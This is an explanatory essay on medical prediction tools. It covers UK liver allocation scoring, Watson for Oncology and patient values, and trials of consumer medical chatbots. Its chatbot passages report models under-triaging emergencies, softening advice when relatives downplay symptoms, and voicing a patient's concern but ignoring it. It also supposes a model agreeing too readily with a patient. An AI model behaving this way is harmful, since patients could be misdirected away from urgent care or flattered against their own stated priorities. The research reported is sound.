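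Suppose that the older patient has a 70% chance of dying before another suitable liver arrives, that the younger one has a 20% chance, and that a later transplant would work just as well. Passing over the older patient would then lose 70% of 11.3 years, or 7.9 years of life on average. Passing over the younger one would lose 20% of 32.6 years, or 6.5 years. The older patient should therefore go first, even when every year of life counts equally.

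But if the younger patient's chance of missing out is 40%, the loss is 13 years and the order reverses. That chance depends partly on the scheme itself. When older patients with higher scores keep joining the list, a younger patient may miss the second and third livers as well as the first. Comparing two patients at a single moment can't settle who should come first, because each decision changes who is still waiting when the next liver arrives.

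Allen and colleagues dealt with this by simulating the allocation of livers before the launch. They built the two survival models from the national transplant registry, then applied them to a separate group of patients. They tried ranking patients by survival on the list alone, by survival after a transplant alone and by the difference between the two, and compared the results with what had happened. Ranking by the difference did best in a comparison of deaths on the list and years of life. Unlike an AUC, the simulation tested the effects of a policy. But Allen and colleagues judged the policies by outcomes that the working group had already chosen, and any simulation must rely on estimates for patients who would have been treated differently.

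Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years after the launch, that patients survived longer from the time they joined the list, and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the list fell, and add that death rates became equal across age groups. This is a serious argument for the scheme, because if older patients used to die on the list more often than younger ones, redirecting livers towards them corrected an inequality as well as creating a new one.

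Later figures are less clear. The monitoring report gives the outcomes for adults who joined the list for a non-emergency transplant, one year after they joined:

| Joined the list | Transplanted | Still on the list | Died, or removed because they became too ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% |
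| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% |

(The remaining patients left the list for other reasons. Each year runs from 20 March, the date on which the scheme began.)

Deaths and removals have stayed below their earlier level, except among people who joined the waiting list during the first year of the pandemic. A smaller share of patients now receives a liver within a year, so the livers are probably reaching more of the people who would otherwise have died soon. The advantage is smaller two years after joining. By then, 12% of those who joined in 2022/23 had died or become too ill, the same share as among those who joined in 2015/16 and higher than the 9% in the scheme's first two years.

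Like the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, these figures can't separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed, including the pandemic and the treatment patients received while they waited. They also can't resolve the objection about younger patients, because a 30-year-old who receives a liver after three years on the list is counted as still waiting after one year and later as a success.

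### Cancer, discomfort and the other route to a liver

The algorithm also had a more ordinary fault, which affected patients with liver cancer. According to the charities' statement, monitoring revealed an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, and NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm to address it. The statement cites a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia and colleagues, whose title calls the algorithm's output "implausible". These critics objected to the output itself, which a correction to the models could in principle fix. The age effect may also contain errors, but correcting them would leave the five-year limit in place.

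It is unclear whether the adjustment worked. The charities asked for an update in April 2025. In the monitoring report, the share of cancer patients who received a transplant within a year varied significantly between 2014 and 2024, depending on when they joined the list. But the test covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the adjustment caused the change or had the intended effect. Cancer patients also fell from 20% of adults joining the list for non-emergency transplants in the year before the scheme to 17% in 2024/25, so a change in their results may partly reflect a change in which patients join.

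For some other patients, the problem is that the score counts only days of life. One person who received a liver at 39 told the charities that they had waited more than three years, and that by the second year they were too ill to work or do much besides sleep. Another, who received one at 46, had itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Some patients reported suicidal thoughts while they waited. The charities chose these accounts, so we can't tell from them how common such experiences are, but they illustrate what a survival forecast leaves out. A day of constant itching counts the same as a day of ordinary life, so relieving the itching adds nothing to the score unless it also lengthens the patient's life.

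Primary sclerosing cholangitis combines this problem with the age effect, because doctors typically diagnose it in people's twenties or thirties. PSC Support wrote in *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement, that livers from donors whose hearts have stopped have been a "lifeline" for some of these patients, because local doctors can choose who receives them. Those doctors can consider suffering that the score leaves out, but NHS Blood and Transplant's policy says that such livers carry about twice the risk of transplant failure. A young patient who keeps ranking too low nationally may therefore get a transplant sooner only by accepting a riskier liver. Local choice also brings back the differences between centres that the national scheme was meant to reduce.

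The charities also want NHS Blood and Transplant to have the score's calculation peer-reviewed and to explain it openly, because it is unclear to patients how much weight each factor carries. The regression is far easier to inspect than a neural network, but this helps patients only if someone shows them the calculation. Even then, they could not work out from the weights alone how a different time limit would change their place in the queue. Attia and colleagues showed the age effect by calculating scores for many patients and comparing them by age.

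### The review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and expected its final report by summer 2025. In September it presented draft recommendations to patients and charities at two online meetings, which PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced. PSC Support's reply to the draft gives the main proposals:

- The score should measure need, using more than UKELD and the risk of death, and could include quality of life.
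- The scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable".
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and a public tool should let people calculate their scores.

If the scheme moves from benefit to need, the change in how it handles age may matter more than the change in principle. The present score already depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and older patients rank higher because they are predicted to die sooner. A need score based on the same forecast would rank people in nearly the same order.

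Reducing the role of age could increase deaths on the waiting list. Suppose that ten livers are available for patients with the same UKELD. Without a transplant, 40% of the older patients and 15% of the younger ones would die within a year, and everyone who receives a liver survives the year. Giving all ten livers to older patients prevents four deaths, while dividing them equally prevents 2.75. If the model is right about older patients, a scheme that ignores age will let more people die on the list in return for giving younger people a better chance of a long life. The number of extra deaths will be smaller if the model exaggerates the danger to older patients. Further research can help to establish whether it does, but someone still has to decide whether the extra deaths are acceptable.

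The word "unadjusted" allows a compromise, such as giving age a smaller effect than the survival model would. Quality of life will be harder to include. PSC Support agrees with the review that there are no well-tested ways to measure it for this purpose, and wants NHS Blood and Transplant to develop and use them. Until then, extra points for particular diagnoses may be a workable substitute, though patients with the same disease would get the same extra points however much they suffer.

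NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) says that in November statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation under Ian Rowe, one of the researchers behind the age study, and Lisa Mumford, a statistician at NHS Blood and Transplant. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still explained the scheme in terms of transplant benefit, so the recommendations had not by then changed who was offered a liver.

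Putting them into practice may take a long time. According to PSC Support, the draft review found that NHS Blood and Transplant had failed for more than five years to make agreed changes to the scheme. The charity wants those changes made before or alongside the redesign, and wants local doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system is shown to be fair.

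## Cancer treatment advice and the patient's own priorities

The liver score compares patients who need the same organ, whereas someone choosing between cancer treatments usually doesn't compete with anyone. A survival forecast still doesn't settle the choice, because the treatment that saves the most lives may also do the most lasting harm. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that software for ranking treatments can make this trade-off for the patient without anyone noticing.

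Her example was Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s. It extracted details such as age, cancer stage and test results from a patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. The program then listed possible treatments, marked green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. Doctors could also open relevant studies and side-effect information for each treatment.

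### The argument for value-flexible systems

A program that ranks treatments needs a standard for what makes one better than another. McDougall reports that Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, and she describes its standard as the longest possible life. But patients want different things, and one person with a terminal illness may choose palliative care while another may choose more chemotherapy. A fixed standard can therefore rank the wrong treatment first for a particular patient, even if the program has every medical fact right.

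McDougall's second concern is that the standard is hidden. A doctor and patient who see a green label may think it marks the right answer, when it only marks the answer that suits one set of priorities.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine how a system ranks treatments, and that it is too late to bring them in once the patient has seen the list. She therefore calls for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by what the individual patient cares about. Designers already had methods for building a community's shared values into technology, but these aren't enough because two patients in the same clinic may disagree. She adds that doctors often fail to involve patients in decisions, and that a program asking about patients' goals could prompt that conversation.

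The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often a ranked list changes what patients choose, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

### Two patients with the same forecasts

An invented example shows why better predictions would not remove the problem. Two patients have the same early cancer and the same forecasts:

| | Alive after five years | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
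| Surgery | 90% | 40% |
| Surveillance | 87% | 10% |

Surveillance means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer grows. Let survival count as 1 and let w be how much the patient minds the lasting harm. A patient with a w of 0.10 would give up 10 percentage points of survival to avoid being certain of the harm. The value of each option is then:

Surgery: 0.90 − 0.40w

Surveillance: 0.87 − 0.10w

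Surgery is better when 0.03 is greater than 0.30w, or when w is below 0.10. This is another form of the decision threshold introduced at the start. For every 100 patients, surgery leaves 3 more alive after five years and 30 more with lasting harm, so choosing it means accepting ten extra cases of harm for each extra survivor.

The first patient has a w of 0.05, which makes surgery worth 0.88 to her and surveillance 0.865, so she should have the operation. The second has a w of 0.20, which makes surgery worth 0.82 to him and surveillance 0.85, so he should choose surveillance. All four forecasts are correct for both patients, but a program that ranks the options by survival will recommend surgery to both.

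The formula is a simplification because it counts the harm equally whether or not the patient survives. If the harm matters only to survivors, and is equally common among survivors and non-survivors, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.11, and the two patients should still choose differently.

### What Watson ranked by

McDougall may be wrong that Watson ranked treatments by survival. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, reports that the recommendations came from the treatment preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Watson did not learn from whether those doctors' patients survived. It searched the literature for relevant studies, but these accompanied the recommendations and did not determine them. Perhaps Watson displayed survival figures beside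 treatments that the doctors had already ranked, which could give the impression that it ranked them by survival.

STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson to advise on bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and that he had not seen it lengthen their lives. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every decision, and could not know whether a treatment deserved a green label without evidence. The group still had to colour-code the treatments for future patients, who might feel very differently about losing a bladder.

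Other accounts of the ranking are vaguer. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* describes green treatments as having strong evidence and amber ones as alternatives a doctor might consider suitable. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* calls the options "confidence-ranked". Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) report in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* that IBM kept the scoring algorithms confidential. The algorithms used information that included contraindications, patients' other illnesses and Memorial Sloan Kettering's treatment preferences.

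If STAT is right, McDougall named the wrong standard, but her argument doesn't depend on that detail. A doctor who prefers one treatment to another has weighed survival against side effects, and a program that copies the doctor's preference also copies that weighing. Kim and colleagues report that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug, for patients over 70 because it can damage the nerves in the hands and feet. The program therefore took harm into account, but it applied the same judgement to a 72-year-old pianist and to a 72-year-old who would accept numb fingers for a better chance of survival.

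Copying doctors' preferences also makes the problem harder to fix. If a program predicts survival and harm separately, someone can then weigh them by the patient's own priorities. This isn't possible if the program has learned only that doctors recommend surgery, because its labels combine the doctors' forecasts with their values.

### Agreement with doctors as the measure of success

Most studies of Watson tested how often it agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 of them and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was often lower for older patients and in hospitals with limited access to the recommended drugs.

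In Kim and colleagues' study of 69 Korean patients, the hospital's team of specialists chose one of Watson's green treatments for only 46.4% of patients. Agreement rose to 87.0% when amber treatments were also counted. The team followed American guidelines for 97.1% of patients, so much of the disagreement was about which of several acceptable treatments should come first. Patients' values can matter most in such choices, but the disagreement could also have come from Watson's tendency to recommend some older drug combinations and from differences in what Korean insurance covered.

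Wu and colleagues include a study of 302 Chinese patients with breast cancer that recorded why treatment differed from Watson's advice. Among the 102 whose cancer had spread, most disagreements arose because a recommended type of drug was not available in China or because doctors preferred a combination of chemotherapy drugs to a single one. Among the other 200, who were having additional treatment after surgery, there were about 46 disagreements. Four patients refused the recommended treatment, another nine refused it because their insurance would not pay, and one could not tolerate it. In the remaining 32 cases, doctors made different choices about chemotherapy. An agreement score counts all of these as mismatches, although a patient's informed refusal of good advice does not show a medical error.

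High agreement with doctors can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 patients are choosing between surgery and surveillance, and 60 have a w of 0.05 and 40 have a w of 0.20. Their doctors recommend surgery to everyone without asking about their priorities. A program that also recommends surgery to everyone will agree with the doctors in every case, but its advice will conflict with the priorities of the 40 patients whose w is 0.20.

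Some studies also compared survival. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors may depart from standard treatment because a patient is too frail for it, and frail patients tend to die sooner anyway. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a study of bowel cancer, in which patients with advanced disease were less likely to receive matching treatment and more likely to die. Even a randomised trial showing longer survival would leave McDougall's question unanswered, because it would not show whether patients thought the extra months were worth the side effects.

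### What became of Watson for Oncology

In 2018, STAT reported that internal IBM slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. According to the report, archived by the AI Incident Database, the slides attributed these largely to Watson's training on a small number of invented patients and on the views of a few specialists for each cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that it believed the errors had arisen during testing and had not reached real patients (Advisory Board, 2018). IBM disputed the report and told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products.

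IBM announced in January 2022 that it would sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, its healthcare business, to the investment firm Francisco Partners (EnterpriseAI, 2022). AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* doesn't include Watson for Oncology in its list of products. Francisco Partners named the new company Merative, according to Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

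The 2018 criticisms concerned whether Watson's advice was medically sound. A program that gave perfect medical advice could still have the fault McDougall described, so the criticisms neither support nor weaken her argument.

### Whether advice can leave the values to the patient

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. He argues that Watson supplies evidence quickly and cheaply, and the doctor and patient then decide what to do. In his view, respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in preparing the evidence. He adds that doctors can also pressure patients or frame the options unfairly, so he finds it odd to worry about this only when a computer ranks the options.

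The distinction works well for a table of outcomes. An entry such as "Surgery: 90% survival, 40% lasting harm" gives both of the invented patients true and useful information, whatever they care about. The distinction works less well for a green label, because ranking surgery above surveillance requires assuming that w is below 0.10. The ranking is still only advice, but it already includes a value judgement.

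Who receives the advice also affects how much it differs from a decision. At the South Korean hospital where Kim and colleagues worked, a team of specialists explained both its own ranking and Watson's to patients. Scientific American describes a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Watson may well have improved care there, since the alternative was treatment by generalists. But they would have found it hard to notice that a recommendation reflected the priorities of doctors in New York.

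Di Nucci is right that human doctors present ranked options too, and McDougall acknowledges that doctors often don't fully share decisions with patients. But a surgeon who undervalues lasting harm misadvises only her own patients, while a program with the same fault misadvises patients in every hospital that uses it. A patient can also ask the surgeon why she prefers the operation. One Korean breast surgeon told STAT that Watson could not explain why it had recommended a drug he would not normally use for that patient.

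Di Nucci also argues that machine learning is well suited to personalising care, and that McDougall should not judge the whole technology by one version of one product. He thinks such systems could account for patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. But he ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical". These two points are hard to reconcile unless the program keeps its forecasts separate from the patient's values. In the example, it could show everyone the same four percentages and then add, "Surgery fits your priorities if you mind the lasting harm less than a 10-point fall in your chance of survival." The medical part would then be the same for every patient, and anyone could check how the patient's values affected the advice.

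In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall rejects the suggestion that she was raising an alarm about technology and repeats that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

### Testing whether a system protects autonomy

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, turn the dispute into something researchers could measure. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, which separates *decisional* autonomy (roughly, making a choice that is one's own) from *practical* autonomy (being able to act on it). They suggest that how Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, a green label could sway a patient's choice. If Watson's trainers had never considered a treatment the patient would have preferred,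 the patient could not choose it from the list.

To estimate the effect on autonomy, they propose measuring *value-congruence*, which is how well the treatment a patient chooses fits what that patient says matters. The measure is used in research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. If all 100 patients in the earlier example follow the program's advice and have surgery, the choice fits the values of 60 of them. If the program first asks about their priorities and 90 then choose the treatment that fits, value-congruence rises from 60% to 90%.

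On this measure, a value-flexible design doesn't automatically protect autonomy. A program with ten sliders might confuse patients into making worse choices than they would after a good conversation about a fixed list. The measure is also limited, because a patient who chose the better of two listed treatments would get the top score even if an unlisted third would have suited them more.

### Asking patients and letting them set the weights

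The simplest way to bring in a patient's values is to ask, but *Accentuating patient values in shared decision-making* (2024) reports that patients and oncologists still discuss values only to a limited extent. This is a problem for Di Nucci's division of labour, which relies on the consultation to supply what the program leaves out. The paper also describes the development of an online tool and communication training for people considering early-phase cancer trials.

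Decision aids offer a more structured way to ask patients about their priorities. In *multicriteria decision analysis*, patients say how much each outcome matters to them and the aid calculates which treatment fits best, much like the calculation with w. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that this method led to decisions more in line with patients' values than other ways of clarifying values did. The methods did not clearly differ in how conflicted patients felt about their decisions, and some of the results the review combined varied a good deal between studies.

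Yilmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, which tested a method that infers weights from a series of choices between hypothetical options. The method improved value-congruence, but people did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. The exercise may have helped people choose well even though the choice still felt hard, or it may have steered them towards whatever the calculation favoured. Measuring value-congruence can't show which happened when the same exercise both measures the values and influences the choice.

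Few people could say whether their w is 0.09 or 0.11, but they rarely need to, because a patient close to the threshold of 0.10 loses little by choosing either treatment. At 0.09, surgery is better by only 0.003, equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of survival, and at 0.11 surveillance is better by the same amount. The weight matters most for patients far from the threshold, and a rough question is usually enough to identify them. A doctor could describe the 3 extra survivors and 30 extra cases of harm that surgery produces per 100 patients, and ask which option sounds better.

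A patient's answer may still change. Someone just diagnosed with cancer may have no settled view about living with incontinence, for example. A patient might begin with a w of 0.20, talk to people who have lived with the condition for years, and settle on 0.05. The recommendation would then switch from surveillance to surgery, even though the forecasts were the same. A program that stored the first answer would keep giving advice based on the patient's old priorities. Under some accounts of shared decision-making, doctors should therefore explore values with their patients, not merely collect them. A value-flexible program would need to let patients revise their answers, and ideally show them how much an answer would have to change to alter the advice.

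### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients can't answer because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor" for such cases. It would be a language model adapted to a patient's data, such as their past writing and health records, to estimate which treatment they would have chosen. Relatives and doctors already have to make this guess, often with little information.

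Suppose that such a predictor correctly predicted for 80% of patients whether their w was above or below 0.10. In the group of 100, it would give 20 people advice that conflicted with their priorities, compared with 40 if everyone had surgery. That would be an improvement for patients who can't communicate. For those who can, asking them is a better way to learn their priorities, and a prediction might discourage the doctor from doing so. *AI knows best?*, a commentary in the Journal of Medical Ethics, names paternalism as one of the traps of predicting preferences with AI.

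The predictor also needs labels, which raise the same difficulties as in earlier cases. Nobody can record what an unconscious patient would choose now. Developers would have to use what people wrote or chose while they were well, but a healthy person's remark that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may be a poor guide to what they would want after an accident. A test against other remarks from the same period could show high accuracy without revealing this problem.

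### Language models and implied weights

Unlike Watson, general-purpose language models can discuss a patient's priorities in ordinary conversation, which could make them more value-flexible. But researchers have often tested them in the same way as Watson. Nearly all of the 15 language-model studies in Wu and colleagues' review compared the models' advice with the decisions of hospital cancer teams. Agreement ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on 10 breast cancer cases to 93% in a study of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 171 prostate cancer patients. The review's search ended in February 2025, and developers have since replaced these models several times.

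Wu and colleagues attribute the 16% largely to the model's inability to account for details specific to each patient. In a Spanish study of 52 people with lung cancer, however, ChatGPT-3.5 tailored its recommendations better when the prompt included such details. Agreement with a cancer team doesn't show whether a model's advice follows the patient's priorities, especially if the team never asked about them.

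The surgery example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give a model the four forecasts without mentioning the patient's priorities, then repeat the request with different chances of lasting harm from surgery. The chance at which the model switches from recommending surgery to recommending surveillance would reveal the weight it applies by default, even if its developers never chose one. A model that switches at 25% is behaving as if w were 0.03/(0.25 − 0.10), or 0.20, and one that switches at 70% is behaving as if w were 0.05.

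The researchers could then add a sentence about the patient, such as "She is a violinist and dreads nerve damage more than an earlier death", and see whether the switching point moves in the right direction and far enough. They would have to score the recommendation and not the sympathetic language around it. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, language models sometimes wrote about a problem with the prediction target and then wrote code that ignored it. A response could similarly acknowledge the violinist's fear and still recommend the operation. A model could also agree with a patient too readily. If she said that survival mattered most to her but that she was "leaning towards" surveillance, simply endorsing surveillance would seem responsive but conflict with her stated priority.

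## Medical chatbots: a right answer that does not lead to the right action

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. People making that decision need to know whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. But researchers have mostly tested whether language models can answer medical questions that someone else has already stated clearly.

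### What an exam question leaves out

MedQA, the most widely used test of medical knowledge for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question has one correct answer, and the model's score is the percentage it gets right. Case vignettes work similarly. A doctor writes a description of a patient, and the model is correct if its diagnosis matches the doctor's.

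*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. They also have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. An exam question would mention the insulin, but in a real conversation the chatbot has to ask about it, because the user may not realise that it matters. The user then has to read far enough to find the warning, understand that it applies to them, and go to hospital.

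Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the gap between a vague complaint and a usable description of the problem. Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. When an exam question supplies the history, much of the diagnostic work is therefore already done.

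### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people do this work with a chatbot. The Oxford team released the study as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

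The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Each completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

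The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
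| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of identifying a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario but in only 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers. This split is approximate because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

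The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), only the first had written "the worst headache I've ever had".

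The second loss occurred because users could not tell which suggestions were good. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

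Poor communication between users and chatbots does not explain all the errors. When Llama 3 was given the full scenario directly, without a user, it named a relevant condition 99% of the time but chose the right action less than half the time.

The result about actions is more important than the one about conditions, because a person with a dangerous headache needs to reach hospital even if they cannot name the cause. On that measure, the chatbots neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed. The score is also crude, because the researchers marked someone who went to the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance as wrong, just like someone who stayed at home. They did report separately whether people underestimated or overestimated the urgency.

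The participants weren't ill, and they received £2.25 each. Unlike real patients, they had a written scenario that they could have copied into the chat. But real patients can answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, and they have a stronger reason to keep asking. The experiment could therefore have made the chatbots look better or worse than they are in practice.

### Newer models and real patients

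The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. OpenAI told KIOS that it had corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. *Study* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

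Tests of newer systems have often left out the human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recommended that some patients in the vignettes with diabetic ketoacidosis see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When a friend or relative in the vignette played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

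OpenAI replied that the study didn't represent how people use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes such failures partly to how researchers set the test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots, mostly models released since March 2025, on 112 psychiatric vignettes. They underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% to 6.7% of emergencies, depending on the analysis. This test and the one OpenAI criticised covered different illnesses and asked for answers differently, so the gap between 52% and 6% doesn't show that one product is safer than another. Neither test shows how a model would respond to an incomplete account of the case.

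Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with one current model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that opened with a vague or harmless-sounding message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from someone with a possible blood clot. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model recommended self-care before the user had answered any questions. That number fell to 0 when the researchers added a general instruction to ask first, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for the next clinician.

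The instruction changed the order of the conversation more than its content. When the user mentioned vomiting, only one of the three models first asked about chronic illness or regular medicines with the instruction, and none did without it. Even without the instruction, the models corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of 9 cases once the user had stated it. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the results show that the problem can occur but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

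*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence, from real users, that asking questions helps. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those that followed standard medical questions and those that chose their own.

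Breda and colleagues also asked doctors to list possible diagnoses from 517 of the same conversations. Other doctors, who didn't know who had written each list, judged the chatbot's lists more accurate. The chatbot achieved this with real symptoms and an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the doctors it was compared with had to work from the chatbot's interview, and could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. A list counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five, and the Oxford trial showed that users can easily miss a correct suggestion even on a shorter list.

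The comparison also needed a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, which only 1,228 participants (9%) reported. The other 91% had no label, like the heart patients whom doctors never sent for catheterisation. Breda and colleagues found that age, sex and type of illness differed little between the two groups, but they could not check whether the chatbot had wrongly reassured people who then never saw a doctor.

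Google has also tested a chatbot that takes patients' histories in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set beforehand, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Even if every conversation were equally likely to go wrong, a true stop rate of about 3% could still produce no stops in 98 conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients received better care.

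Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that tracked what patients intended to do, and what care they actually sought, after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The physician Robert Wachter makes a broader case for chatbots, telling KIOS that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" for people who struggle to afford or reach a doctor. The Oxford control group doesn't refute this, because its members had access to reliable websites and were familiar with a free health service.

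Doctors don't always benefit from a chatbot's answer either, though they may be better placed than patients to use it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of doctors who had access to it. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it supplied the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

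### When the most likely diagnosis is the wrong thing to report

Even if users communicate perfectly and the chatbot always names the most likely diagnosis, its advice can be dangerous, because exam questions test for the single best answer and not for how bad the other possible diagnoses would be.

Imagine 1,000 people with identical symptoms. Of these, 900 have a pulled muscle that will heal by itself, and the other 100 have a condition that kills half of those left untreated but only 5% of those treated promptly. A chatbot that tells all 1,000 people they have pulled a muscle is right 90% of the time, and no chatbot with the same information can be more accurate. But if everyone stays at home, 50 people will die, compared with five if everyone goes to hospital.

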